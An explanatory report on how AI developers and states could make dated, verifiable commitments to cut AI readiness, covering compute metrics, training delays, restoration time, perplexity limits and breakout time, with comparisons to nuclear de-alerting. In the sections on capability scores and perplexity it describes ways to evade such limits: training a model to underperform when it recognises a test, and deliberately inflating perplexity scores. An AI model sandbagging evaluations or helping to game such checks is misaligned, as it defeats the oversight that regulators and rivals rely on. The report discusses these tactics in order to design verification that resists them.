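# Verifiable, time-bound commitments to reduce the readiness of AI systems

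## What is a dated commitment to reduce AI readiness?

A dated commitment to reduce AI readiness is a promise by an AI developer or a state to cut its AI computing, or its ability to deploy AI systems, by a stated amount by a stated date, in a way that others can check. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced something close to this on 30 November 2026, when it said it had moved the pretraining of its next model (the first and usually the largest computing stage in making one) from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A critic asked in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* how anyone outside the company could know, since no outsider had seen the November date or would see the day training began.

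Readiness here means how soon, and at what scale, an actor could use an AI system if it decided to. Some people want to reduce readiness to gain time for safety research, while others worry more about rivalry between states. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, warns that competition over the most capable models could turn into an arms race and proposes ways for each side to check the other's claims.

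### The five parts of a commitment

A commitment of this kind has five parts: whom it binds, what it reduces, the baseline for measuring the reduction, the date by which it must be met or until which it lasts, and who verifies it.

A hypothetical company, Northfield, has chips that draw an average of 200 megawatts for training AI models in the last quarter of 2026. It promises to cut this by 30 per cent, to 140 megawatts, by 30 June 2027 and to hold it there until 31 December. An outside auditor will read the power meters. If any one part of this commitment were missing, Northfield could keep its promise while changing almost nothing.

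If the promise covers only Northfield's own buildings, the company can move 60 megawatts of training into rented halls abroad, a workaround that the UN board mentions. If it limits the number of training runs rather than the power they draw, Northfield can do seven runs instead of ten and make each one bigger. If the baseline is the 300 megawatts that Northfield had planned for mid-2027, a 30 per cent cut permits 210, which is more than it uses today. Without a deadline the company is never late, and without an end date it can drop to 140 megawatts on 30 June and return to 200 the next morning. If nobody reads the meters, Northfield can announce the cut whether or not the load has fallen.

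What a promise can cover also depends on who makes it. A company can bind itself and the firms it controls. A state can bind its armed forces and, if it passes a law, the companies on its territory. A government that promises a national reduction without such a law may be unable to deliver it.

Verification is how others establish whether an actor is keeping a commitment. The UN board lists four ways to verify commitments on AI: audits by people with access, software records that are hard to falsify, devices built into or attached to the hardware, and legal protection for employees who speak up. The board accepts self-reporting as a starting point but says it cannot replace outside oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay setting out Anthropic's plans, its chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors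 who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. This partly answers Anthropic's critic, since an evaluator could presumably look at a training calendar, but a rival or a regulator would learn nothing from that until the evaluator published what the calendar showed.

### Chips, training and weights

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Developers install thousands of them in data centres, buildings with large power supplies, cooling, and fast links between the machines. "Compute" is the processing the chips do, measured in arithmetic operations, chip-hours, or the electrical power the chips draw.

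One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and it is the usual unit for the size of a training run. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, which summarises an international scientific review. The number is easier to grasp as a product:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

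For illustration, 50,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second would perform about 10^26 FLOP if they ran at 40 per cent of full speed for 60 days. The run would use 72 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would draw a steady 70 megawatts.

These units are not interchangeable. Newer chips do more operations with the same electricity, so a developer that replaces its hardware can increase the FLOP it performs without using more power. Northfield's 140 megawatts would be a smaller reduction in operations than it looks if the company bought more efficient chips in the meantime.

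Training produces a model. During pretraining, chips process a vast body of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts that data well. In a 2024 interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Amodei said that this stage alone can last months and uses tens of thousands of chips. The model then undergoes further training, some of it based on people scoring its outputs, followed by safety tests.

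Training produces the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Inference is running that model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Training and inference can use many of the same chips, so a data hall that stops training may be serving users, or a military customer, within days.

A model can therefore be out of use and still be available. To withdraw one, a developer shuts down the programs that serve it to users, but the weights stay in storage. Copying them takes very little time compared with the months of computing that produced them. To bring the model back, the developer loads the weights onto unused chips and restarts the programs. Deleting the weights would be a stronger step, but outsiders would have to trust that no copy survived. If the developer has already released the weights publicly, it cannot withdraw the model.

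A company can still use a model internally when it is unavailable to the public. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in 2024 that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to generate training data for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to help judge that model's outputs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays the claim, along with press reports that recent large training runs had disappointed the leading companies.

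### What a promise can cover

A commitment may cover the start of a training run, total compute, a developer's internal use of a model, its release to customers, or its deployment by armed forces. An actor can limit any one of these without limiting the others.

A promise about **starting a training run** affects models that do not exist yet, so it does not reduce what the developer can do today. For example, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept selling its current models and continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. Amodei expected that research to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

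**Total compute** covers everything the chips do, and it has the advantage of being physical. The UN board gives several reasons for building checks around it. Developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, requires a great deal of compute. Large clusters are hard to hide, and chips can be counted. Suppliers can refuse access to chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. The drawback is that a reduction in total compute affects a hospital's transcription service as well as the next frontier model, unless the promise separates the two.

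**Internal use** is harder for outsiders to see, but it may be important because developers use their own models to build the next ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He estimates that the 14-day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up that research. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the delay, which happens once, while the wait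 would recur with each new model. Lifland also thinks his model slightly understates the delay's effect, and such forecasts are very uncertain. Still, the size of the gap suggests that what a commitment covers can matter more than how long it lasts.

**Release** is the easiest of the four to observe, at least in part, since anyone with an account can see which models a company offers, though not which ones it is holding back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on the general release of new advanced models. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* describes a postponement of some of them. Meanwhile, two new models that Anthropic had released on 9 November stayed on sale. All of this can be true at once, but a reader would need a list of the models concerned to tell whether Anthropic was keeping to its pause.

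When a military fields an AI system, it issues the system to units that may use it in operations. No public storefront shows outsiders that this has happened. The system may not depend on a data centre either, since the software can run on a drone or a missile. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles. A state could thus make promises about both its data centres and its drones in the same document, even though others could check only the promise about data centres.

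### Cuts, caps, delays and pauses

A cut lowers a level below its baseline. A cap sets a maximum, which may be well above the present level. A delay postpones the start of an activity, and a pause stops an activity for a time, after which the actor may resume it where it left off.

These differences are large because the field is growing so fast. The UN board estimates that the compute used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. A developer on that trend that halved its training compute would return to its level of six months earlier. A cap at four times its present level would not constrain it for a year. A six-week delay would leave it about 15 per cent below the trend if the delay shifted its whole schedule. Delaying one run is unlikely to do that, because chips keep arriving while the run waits, and the developer can start a bigger run in January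 than it could have started in November.

Each type of commitment needs different dates. A cut needs a date by which the actor reaches the lower level and another until which it stays there. A cap needs only the date until which it applies. A delay needs both the original start date and the new one, because the original is its baseline. Outsiders have the least information in this case. In 2024 Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Opus would come out "later this year", but the phrase was later removed from its website, and Amodei said only that the model would arrive at some point. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a launch was delayed for safety or because the results were poor or the model cost too much to run.

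A pause may end on a date or on a condition. A date is easier to check, but a condition may be more sensible, since there is little point in resuming on schedule if the safety work is unfinished. Anthropic's delay combines the two, because Amodei promised to extend it if the company was not satisfied with safety and security progress by January. Someone could in principle audit the six-week minimum, but Anthropic would decide whether to extend the delay.

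People use these words loosely, which causes confusion. The critic at techtrenches.dev calls Anthropic's delay a pause, while Amodei, in the essay that announced the delay, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for negotiating an international slowdown with China. Amodei and Lifland disagree about halting the research itself, but neither objects to starting one training run six weeks late.

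### The comparison with nuclear alert

Writers who look for a precedent usually turn to de-alerting nuclear weapons, which means lengthening the time a state needs to launch its warheads, for instance by storing them apart from their missiles. This is a reversible physical change that reduces readiness without disarming anyone, and an AI developer would do roughly the same if it kept its weights and switched off its chips. Cold War imagery is already part of the wider debate. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Amodei essay as picturing AI as a strategic weapon in the hands of states. But the analogy could fail in several places. Inspectors can count warheads, but weights are a file that anyone with access can duplicate. AI chips, unlike stored missiles, earn money every hour they run, so idling them costs more and the temptation to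 restart them is stronger. De-alerting is useful only if putting the weapons back on alert takes long enough for the other side to notice and respond, and an AI equivalent would have to meet the same test.

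## How could the readiness of an AI system be measured?

A missile crew's readiness can be measured as the time, in minutes or days, between an order and a launch. AI has no accepted equivalent. Using an AI system requires chips, electricity, model weights and enough capability for the task, and each is measured in a different unit. An actor can sharply reduce one of these measures without changing another that a rival may care about more.

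The table shows how Northfield's promise to cut its training power from 200 to 140 megawatts would affect seven possible measures of readiness. The calculations are based on three assumptions: each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the company keeps the promise by switching off surplus chips, and its largest training run occupies 50,000 chips for 60 days. All the figures are illustrative.

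| Measure | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Training chips owned | 143,000 | 143,000 |
| Chip-hours of training per day | 3.4 million | 2.4 million |
| Power for training | 200 megawatts | 140 megawatts |
| FLOP in the largest training run | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Copies of its model serving customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Best model's score on a test of ability | 70 | 70 |
| Time needed to return to 200 megawatts | none | a few hours |

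Only the chip-hours and megawatts fall. The remaining 100,000 chips are more than enough for the largest run, and the model that customers use is unchanged. This would give a rival little reassurance about Northfield's next model and none about a thousand copies of the present one.

### Chips, chip-hours and power

The number of chips an actor owns limits what it can do without outside help. This number changes slowly because chips take time to buy and install, so it is a decent measure of potential, but a poor one of activity, since a chip in a crate counts the same as one in a running cluster. It also leaves out rented chips, and old and new chips count equally unless the parties agree on a conversion rate.

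Chip-hours measure how much chips are used. Microsoft pretrained its MAI-Base-2 model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, or about 14.6 million chip-hours, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). The illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier took 72 million chip-hours on slower chips, so the two runs differ less in computation than in chip-hours.

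The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an hour of use, since a chip may be switched on, reserved for a job, or calculating. If engineers raise the share of full speed that their chips achieve from 40 to 50 per cent, the same chip-hours yield 25 per cent more operations. A limit on average use also allows periods of full use. A company that promised 30 per cent fewer chip-hours over a 90-day quarter could leave its chips idle for 27 days and run them at full capacity for the other 63.

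An outsider can meter a site's electrical power without seeing any code, but the reading doesn't show what the chips are doing. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, points out that running a model for users also takes a great deal of compute, and more of it for bigger models. Northfield could cut its training by 60 megawatts, use that power to serve customers' requests, and draw as much electricity as before.

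One answer is to limit the share of compute that goes to each purpose. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that American developers might have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with wide internal access would check the split.

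If a company limits the share of its chips used to develop new models, it can keep earning money from the rest, which makes the promise cheaper to keep. But the amount allowed grows with the fleet. If the fleet grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, 5 per cent of it will equal the whole of today's fleet in a little over three years. The limit slows the development of new models but pushes companies to run existing ones as widely as possible. That may be fine if the worry is a developer's next model, but it makes things worse if the worry is how many AI systems a state could use against an adversary next week, because it keeps a large fleet running.

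### The size of a training run

FLOP per training run has a practical advantage over chip-hours, because a developer can calculate it from its plans before the run begins and newer chips do not distort it. This helps to explain why drafters of AI laws and treaties so often use it. However, it does not account for the number of runs, the models that already exist, or how well a developer uses its operations.

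Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told employees in October that the company had pretrained a stronger model than the one underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. No one outside Microsoft has confirmed the claim. If it is roughly right, a FLOP limit just low enough to forbid OpenAI's training run would have allowed Microsoft's, even if Microsoft had used nearly four times as much compute as it did.

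Limits on pretraining also leave developers other ways to improve their models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that the laws then in preparation largely assumed that better models would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a finished model does more computing on each question before it answers. A developer can improve a model this way without a new pretraining run. Training after pretraining also uses compute, and a treaty would have to specify whether it counts towards the same total. If it does not, developers could move compute from pretraining to later training.

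### Baselines and catching up

Whatever the unit, a percentage cut means little until the parties know how fast the number was going to grow. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the computing performance of the leading clusters grows about 2.5 times a year. On that trend, the delay that a cut from the planned level produces is:

months of delay = 12 × ln(1 / share remaining) / ln(yearly growth factor)

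If growth is 2.5 times a year, a cut of 30 per cent would set the actor back about 4.7 months, a cut of half about nine months, and a cut of 90 per cent about two and a half years. These figures are illustrative and assume steady growth.

A cut from a planned level can still allow growth, as with Northfield's 300-megawatt plan. On this trend, an actor that promises to end the year 30 per cent below its planned compute will still be running 1.75 times as much as it is now.

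Growth may not stay at that pace. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger clusters lengthen the time from the start of a project to a finished product, and that investors will want to see returns before they pay for each further step. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, the same 30 per cent cut would set an actor back about ten and a half months instead of 4.7. A percentage cut could turn out to be much harsher or milder than both sides expected when they signed.

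A developer can also make up the lost computing after the reduction ends. Suppose it halves its use of a cluster for 90 days, losing the equivalent of 45 days at the previous level. If it then runs the cluster at 150 per cent of that level for the next 90 days, it will have done as much computing over the six months as if it had made no commitment.

A cluster already running at full capacity cannot surge by 50 per cent unless the developer rents or installs more chips. If the developer's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it would own 50 per cent more after a little over five months anyway. But it presumably had other plans for those chips, and using them for the postponed work would delay other work. The surge is a true recovery only if the extra capacity would not otherwise have existed.

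A limit on the cumulative total would close this gap. The developer could promise to use no more than 135 full-cluster days in the 180-day period, which would leave it no room to make up the loss. Such a limit suits a training run, which depends on the total number of operations the developer accumulates. It is nearly useless for limiting the ability to deploy a system at short notice, because a developer that has used few chip-hours all year can still switch on all its chips at once.

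Developers can also prepare during a halt. AI Futures Project warns that during a full pause on training, companies might generate and store training data for later use while their engineers keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Training would then resume from a better starting point, even though a meter would have correctly recorded a reduction throughout the pause.

### Copies of a model

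The scale of an existing AI system is how many copies of it can run at once and how fast they can work. A copy here means one set of weights loaded into the memory of a group of chips. The number of copies that can run at once is probably the closest equivalent in computing to the number of weapons in service, and measures of training don't include it.

Memory limits how many copies of a model a fleet of chips can run. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running series of forum comments on AI hardware, gives 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes for an eight-chip server of Nvidia's older types and 14 to 20 terabytes for a rack of its newer ones. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. One older server could not hold the model, but one newer rack could hold four copies with some working memory to spare.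 Counting chips without considering their memory could therefore give a misleading picture of which of two rivals was readier to deploy a large model.

Counting copies is an imperfect measure, because a single copy can handle many requests at once. A company could halve the number of copies and double the load on each, though answers would be slower. Counting output may make more sense. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, so a promise could limit the number of tokens that a company's systems produce in a day.

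Models improve at turning tokens into useful work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of professional tasks, with 22 per cent fewer output tokens. If that held in ordinary use, a company under an unchanged daily token limit could complete about 28 per cent more tasks by switching to the newer model. These are OpenAI's own results, and they cover a particular set of tasks. Still, a two-year commitment would probably outlast several such replacements, so it would need a way to adjust the limit.

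### Restoration time

Restoration time is how long it takes to return to the earlier level of readiness after an order to reverse a reduction. It is the closest match to what de-alerting changes in a nuclear force, and it would show how quickly most AI reductions could be reversed.

Moving the weights is quick. Two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, take 160 seconds to transfer over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second. So an actor that keeps its weights in a vault in another city, but leaves its chips idle and powered on, gives its rival a few minutes, plus the time the programs take to load and start. These numbers are illustrative, but even a link ten times slower would transfer the weights in less than half an hour.

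The hardware takes longer to restore. As a rough guess, engineers might need hours or days to restart racks that were fully switched off and find the faulty parts. If they had removed the chips and stored them elsewhere, they would have to transport, reinstall, reconnect and test them, which for a large cluster would plausibly take weeks or months. If the actor had sold or destroyed the chips, it would have to buy new ones and wait for delivery. The largest clusters have the longest lead times, as Epoch AI notes, and would presumably be among the slowest to replace.

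Those estimates hold only if the actor has no other chips to use. Northfield may have dismantled a training hall with 43,000 chips, but if it has as many chips serving customers in the next building, it can suspend that service and regain the lost capacity the same day. An estimate of restoration time is therefore much more informative if it covers all the chips the actor could use, including those it could rent or, if it is a state, requisition, than if it covers one cluster.

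Capacity returns in stages. Suppose a state could run 10,000 copies of a model before a reduction and would need 60 days to get back to that number, but could have 1,000 running within an hour. Those 1,000 copies might be plenty for a cyber operation. A better commitment would state how much capacity the actor can recover by when, for example no more than 2 per cent within a day and 10 per cent within 30 days.

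A large advantage of restoration time over the other measures is that people could test it. The parties could agree on a small part of a stood-down cluster, order a restart, and time it. But the actor being tested has a strong incentive to work slowly. If the restart takes a week, the test proves only that a week is enough, and a motivated crew might do it faster.

### Capability scores

None of these quantities measures what a model can do. A cluster running a weak model may be harmless, while even a small one may be dangerous if it runs a very strong model. Some proposals therefore limit capability itself, usually measured by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known ways of marking the answers. AI Futures Project suggests that a government could use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, to judge whether its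 limits on compute were working and adjust them.

A capability score reflects better algorithms and data, which a count of chips or FLOP does not. But the score is the same whether one copy of a model is running or a million. It also comes late, because testers can't score a model until the developer already has the weights.

A developer could also cheat by training its model to do badly when it recognises a test, so that it appears to stay under the limit. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. This may be right, but it requires far deeper access than a rival state would normally get.

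The same proposals contain a simpler alternative, using a model's age. Developers could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier, so nobody would need to score anything. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much shorter version of the same idea. The parties would still need a firm definition of "finished", since a developer can keep training an old model without renaming it. Someone would also have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research, which AI Futures Project expects auditors to manage "with some iteration".

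### Perplexity as a common limit

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure somewhere between a count of compute and a test of ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asked developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time and, before each new token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, takes its logarithm, and averages over the whole text:

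log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each actual token)

Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to this power, and lower values are better. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) explains that a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and that a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

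OpenAI published log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It later moved to a model at about 0.76, which began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI's staff had been giving its predecessors for more than a year. Pachocki expects more large changes between about 0.68 and 0.70. Converting the figures makes them somewhat easier to grasp, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

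| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Expected window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

From the first ChatGPT to the models Pachocki is worried about, the geometric mean probability of the right token rose only from 37 to 50 per cent. Both figures are this high partly because the test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

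One argument for using perplexity is that it has stayed meaningful as benchmarks became obsolete. Pachocki writes that the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were of little use by the time of GPT-4, whereas his company has tracked perplexity throughout. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who argues that much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute alone would miss. Developers can also follow the loss (log-perplexity) during a training run, so they could in principle stop just short of a limit. That is much harder when the limit is on a capability that nobody can test for until later.

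Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity. Developers use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not capture improvements made outside pretraining, especially the step-by-step reasoning that has made models much more capable. And no one knows the lowest possible score, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller drops in perplexity will accompany larger gains in ability.

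OpenAI's record supports the concern about reasoning. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes that the published scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of that progress. Caputo had warned of this problem with laws built around pretraining. Since GPT-5.3, however, the scores have improved quickly, so pretraining is again a large part of the progress, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the graph of these scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

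The sharpest objection is that a model's score depends on how its developer splits text into tokens. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 had about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, and that practice varies between companies. David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to guess individually, so Anthropic's models would get lower scores and appear closer to any fixed limit.

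An illustrative calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that two models predict a text equally well, each with a loss of 0.19 per character. If the first model's tokens average four characters, its loss per token is 4 × 0.19 = 0.76. If the second model's tokens average three characters, its loss per token is 3 × 0.19 = 0.57. On Pachocki's scale, the first model is at the level at which models began to solve open problems in mathematics, and the second is far past the window that he wants the industry to prepare for.

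Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the problem. Manheim reports that three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment was not hard and that the company was not making a specific proposal. He accepts that the wording leaves room for an adjustment, but objects that a company acting in good faith should not leave it to its competitors to explain why a rule needs changing to be fair to them. The employees are right about the mathematics, and an agreement could easily specify a fixed test text and a score per character.

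Microsoft has shown that two companies can at least test their models on the same text. With OpenAI's permission, it ran MAI-Base-2 on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, close to the score of the model beneath GPT-5.6 Sol, according to IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*. That result is more modest than the one Suleyman, Microsoft's AI head, claimed in October, when he told employees that Microsoft's model was "stronger". He also promised to share Microsoft's progress on a test set that both companies keep out of training. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he does not consider scores from different companies directly comparable.

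Deliberate gaming of the score is a harder problem. In a comment beneath Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. One crude way would be to reduce every probability by a tenth and spread the amount removed evenly over all possible tokens. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, but its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1, for example from 0.68 to 0.78. An auditor who could examine the model closely would notice this, but might miss a subtler version spread through the training. Manheim replies that perplexity is still harder to game than most of the alternatives, but concedes that intentional sabotage would be trivial.

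Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute, or make developers wait before they deploy new models. Besides gaming, he worries that if developers stop at a certain score but continue their research, they accumulate better methods, and whoever ends the pause can use all of them at once. Another critic, Andrew O'Shei, argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026) for testing what models do in isolated environments, including whether they complete tasks and respect the limits on their access, because predicting text well is only loosely related to real-world risk.

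Ajeya Cotra of METR was more favourable and, according to Mowshowitz, called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes. Pachocki proposed a limit that would last until a condition is met, but he did not specify the first limit, the condition or a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to the idea. The proposal also would not reduce anyone's present readiness, since every model above the limit could keep running in any number of copies.

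### AI breakout time

Some advocates of an AI pause want to measure readiness by "breakout time", the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from what an agreement permits to a capability it prohibits, such as AI that improves itself without human help or that enables a biological attack. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having the material for a bomb. The parties to an AI agreement would choose a minimum breakout time, perhaps two or three years, and set all the other limits to preserve it.

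Breakout time is useful because it measures how long a government would have to detect a violation and respond. The parties can also use it to trade one limit against another. They might permit a stronger model if everyone holds fewer chips, or allow more chips if developers delete the weights of their strongest models. When someone publishes a more efficient training method, the breakout time shrinks for everybody, and the parties would have to tighten a limit to restore it.

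The trouble is that no one can read breakout time off an instrument. Someone has to estimate how far away the dangerous capability is, how fast a secret project would move, and how much its own AI systems would speed it up. An illustration shows how much rides on these guesses. Let "effective compute" stand for compute multiplied by improvements in efficiency. Suppose that the dangerous capability needs 100 times the effective compute of the best permitted model, and that a secret project could increase its effective compute fourfold each year. The breakout time is then:

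ln(100) / ln(4) ≈ 3.3 years

If the capability needs only 10 times as much, the estimate drops to 1.7 years. If the project also gains tenfold a year instead of fourfold, because its models do much of the research, the estimate drops to one year. Even careful forecasts of AI progress are routinely off by factors like these.

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb takes, and having half of it does not make the other half easier to produce. With AI, better models help to build better models, so the last part of the progress toward a threshold may be the fastest. The threshold is also unknown. Pachocki says he does not know what capabilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 window and that his company may not be testing for them. Mowshowitz records that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted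 which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis.

Advocates answer that wide uncertainty is a reason to require a large margin, so that an estimated three years still leaves one if the estimate is badly wrong. That is reasonable as engineering, but it demands much more of developers. Some advocates think that self-improving AI may be only a year or two away at the present rate, in which case a three-year margin would require developers to give up models they already sell. Each side's experts would also have reason to dispute the estimate whenever a new result appeared, since a small change in an assumption could decide whether a company had to shut down its best product. Violations would be harder to prove than with a chip limit, because a party accused of having too short a breakout time can always produce a forecast that puts it above the required minimum.

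## What did taking nuclear weapons off alert change, and what could be checked?

A missile is on alert when its crew can launch it within minutes of an order. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) estimated that the United States and Russia could together launch more than 5,000 warheads within half an hour, and they wanted both countries to make such a fast launch physically impossible. The time a missile taken off alert needs before it can fire again depends on known steps, such as driving a crew to a silo or fitting a warhead, so it is easier to estimate than an AI breakout time.

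### Why missiles are ready to fire within minutes

Each side feared that the other would strike first at its missiles and command posts. Silos don't move, so an attacker knows where to aim. A land-based missile takes about 25 minutes to fly between the two countries, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take only 15. A government that waits for the explosions may have few land-based missiles left to retaliate with. Both countries therefore prepared to launch on warning, which means firing after radars and satellites detect an attack but before the warheads land.

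Russia had more reason to launch quickly. In 1997 it usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, and most of its truck-mounted missiles sat in garages, which protect them less well than silos do. Its procedures allowed less than 15 minutes to detect an attack, decide on a response and pass on the order. American crews also have little time, with three or four minutes to judge whether a warning is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

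On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was an American scientific probe sent to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people. President Boris Yeltsin spoke by phone with his advisers while holding the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear launch. After about eight minutes, officers concluded that the rocket was heading out to sea. According to Blair and colleagues, this was only a few minutes before the deadline for responding to an attack.

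### Physical ways to slow a launch

*De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles*, a technical paper from the US Sandia National Laboratories, evaluates de-alerting measures for missiles in silos, on land vehicles and in submarines. For a missile in a silo, the simplest measure is to pin open the switch that lets its engine ignite. Nobody can then fire the missile remotely until a maintenance crew has entered the silo, removed the pin and closed the switch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) favours this method because it is quick to apply and the United States has used it before.

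Crews can also disable the silo itself. High-pressure gas opens Russian silo lids, and if crews removed the device that generates it, opening a lid would take a large crane. The 1997 article *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety* suggests placing heavy objects on the lids of both countries' silos. Other methods disable the missile, such as removing the battery that powers its guidance in flight or replacing its pointed nose cone with a flat cover that shelters the warheads but makes flight impossible.

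Submarines need different methods. About half of the American missile submarines at sea in 1997 were already on "modified alert" while they travelled to their launch stations, and most could have stayed that way. Their crews needed about 18 hours to get ready, partly because they had to remove plates from the launch tubes. American crews could also have removed the missiles' guidance systems and stored them on board. Russian crews could not do this because they could not reach their missiles from inside the submarine. A navy can also keep its submarines out of range. For example, a submarine that was 1,000 kilometres too far away and travelled at 37 kilometres an hour would need 27 hours to come within range.

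The table shows what it takes to reverse each step and what the other side could see, assuming inspections like those under START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991.

| Step | What reversing it takes | What others could see |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning ignition switches | A crew visit to each silo | The pin, but only from inside the silo |
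| Disabling silo lids | Heavy equipment at each silo | The equipment, probably by satellite |
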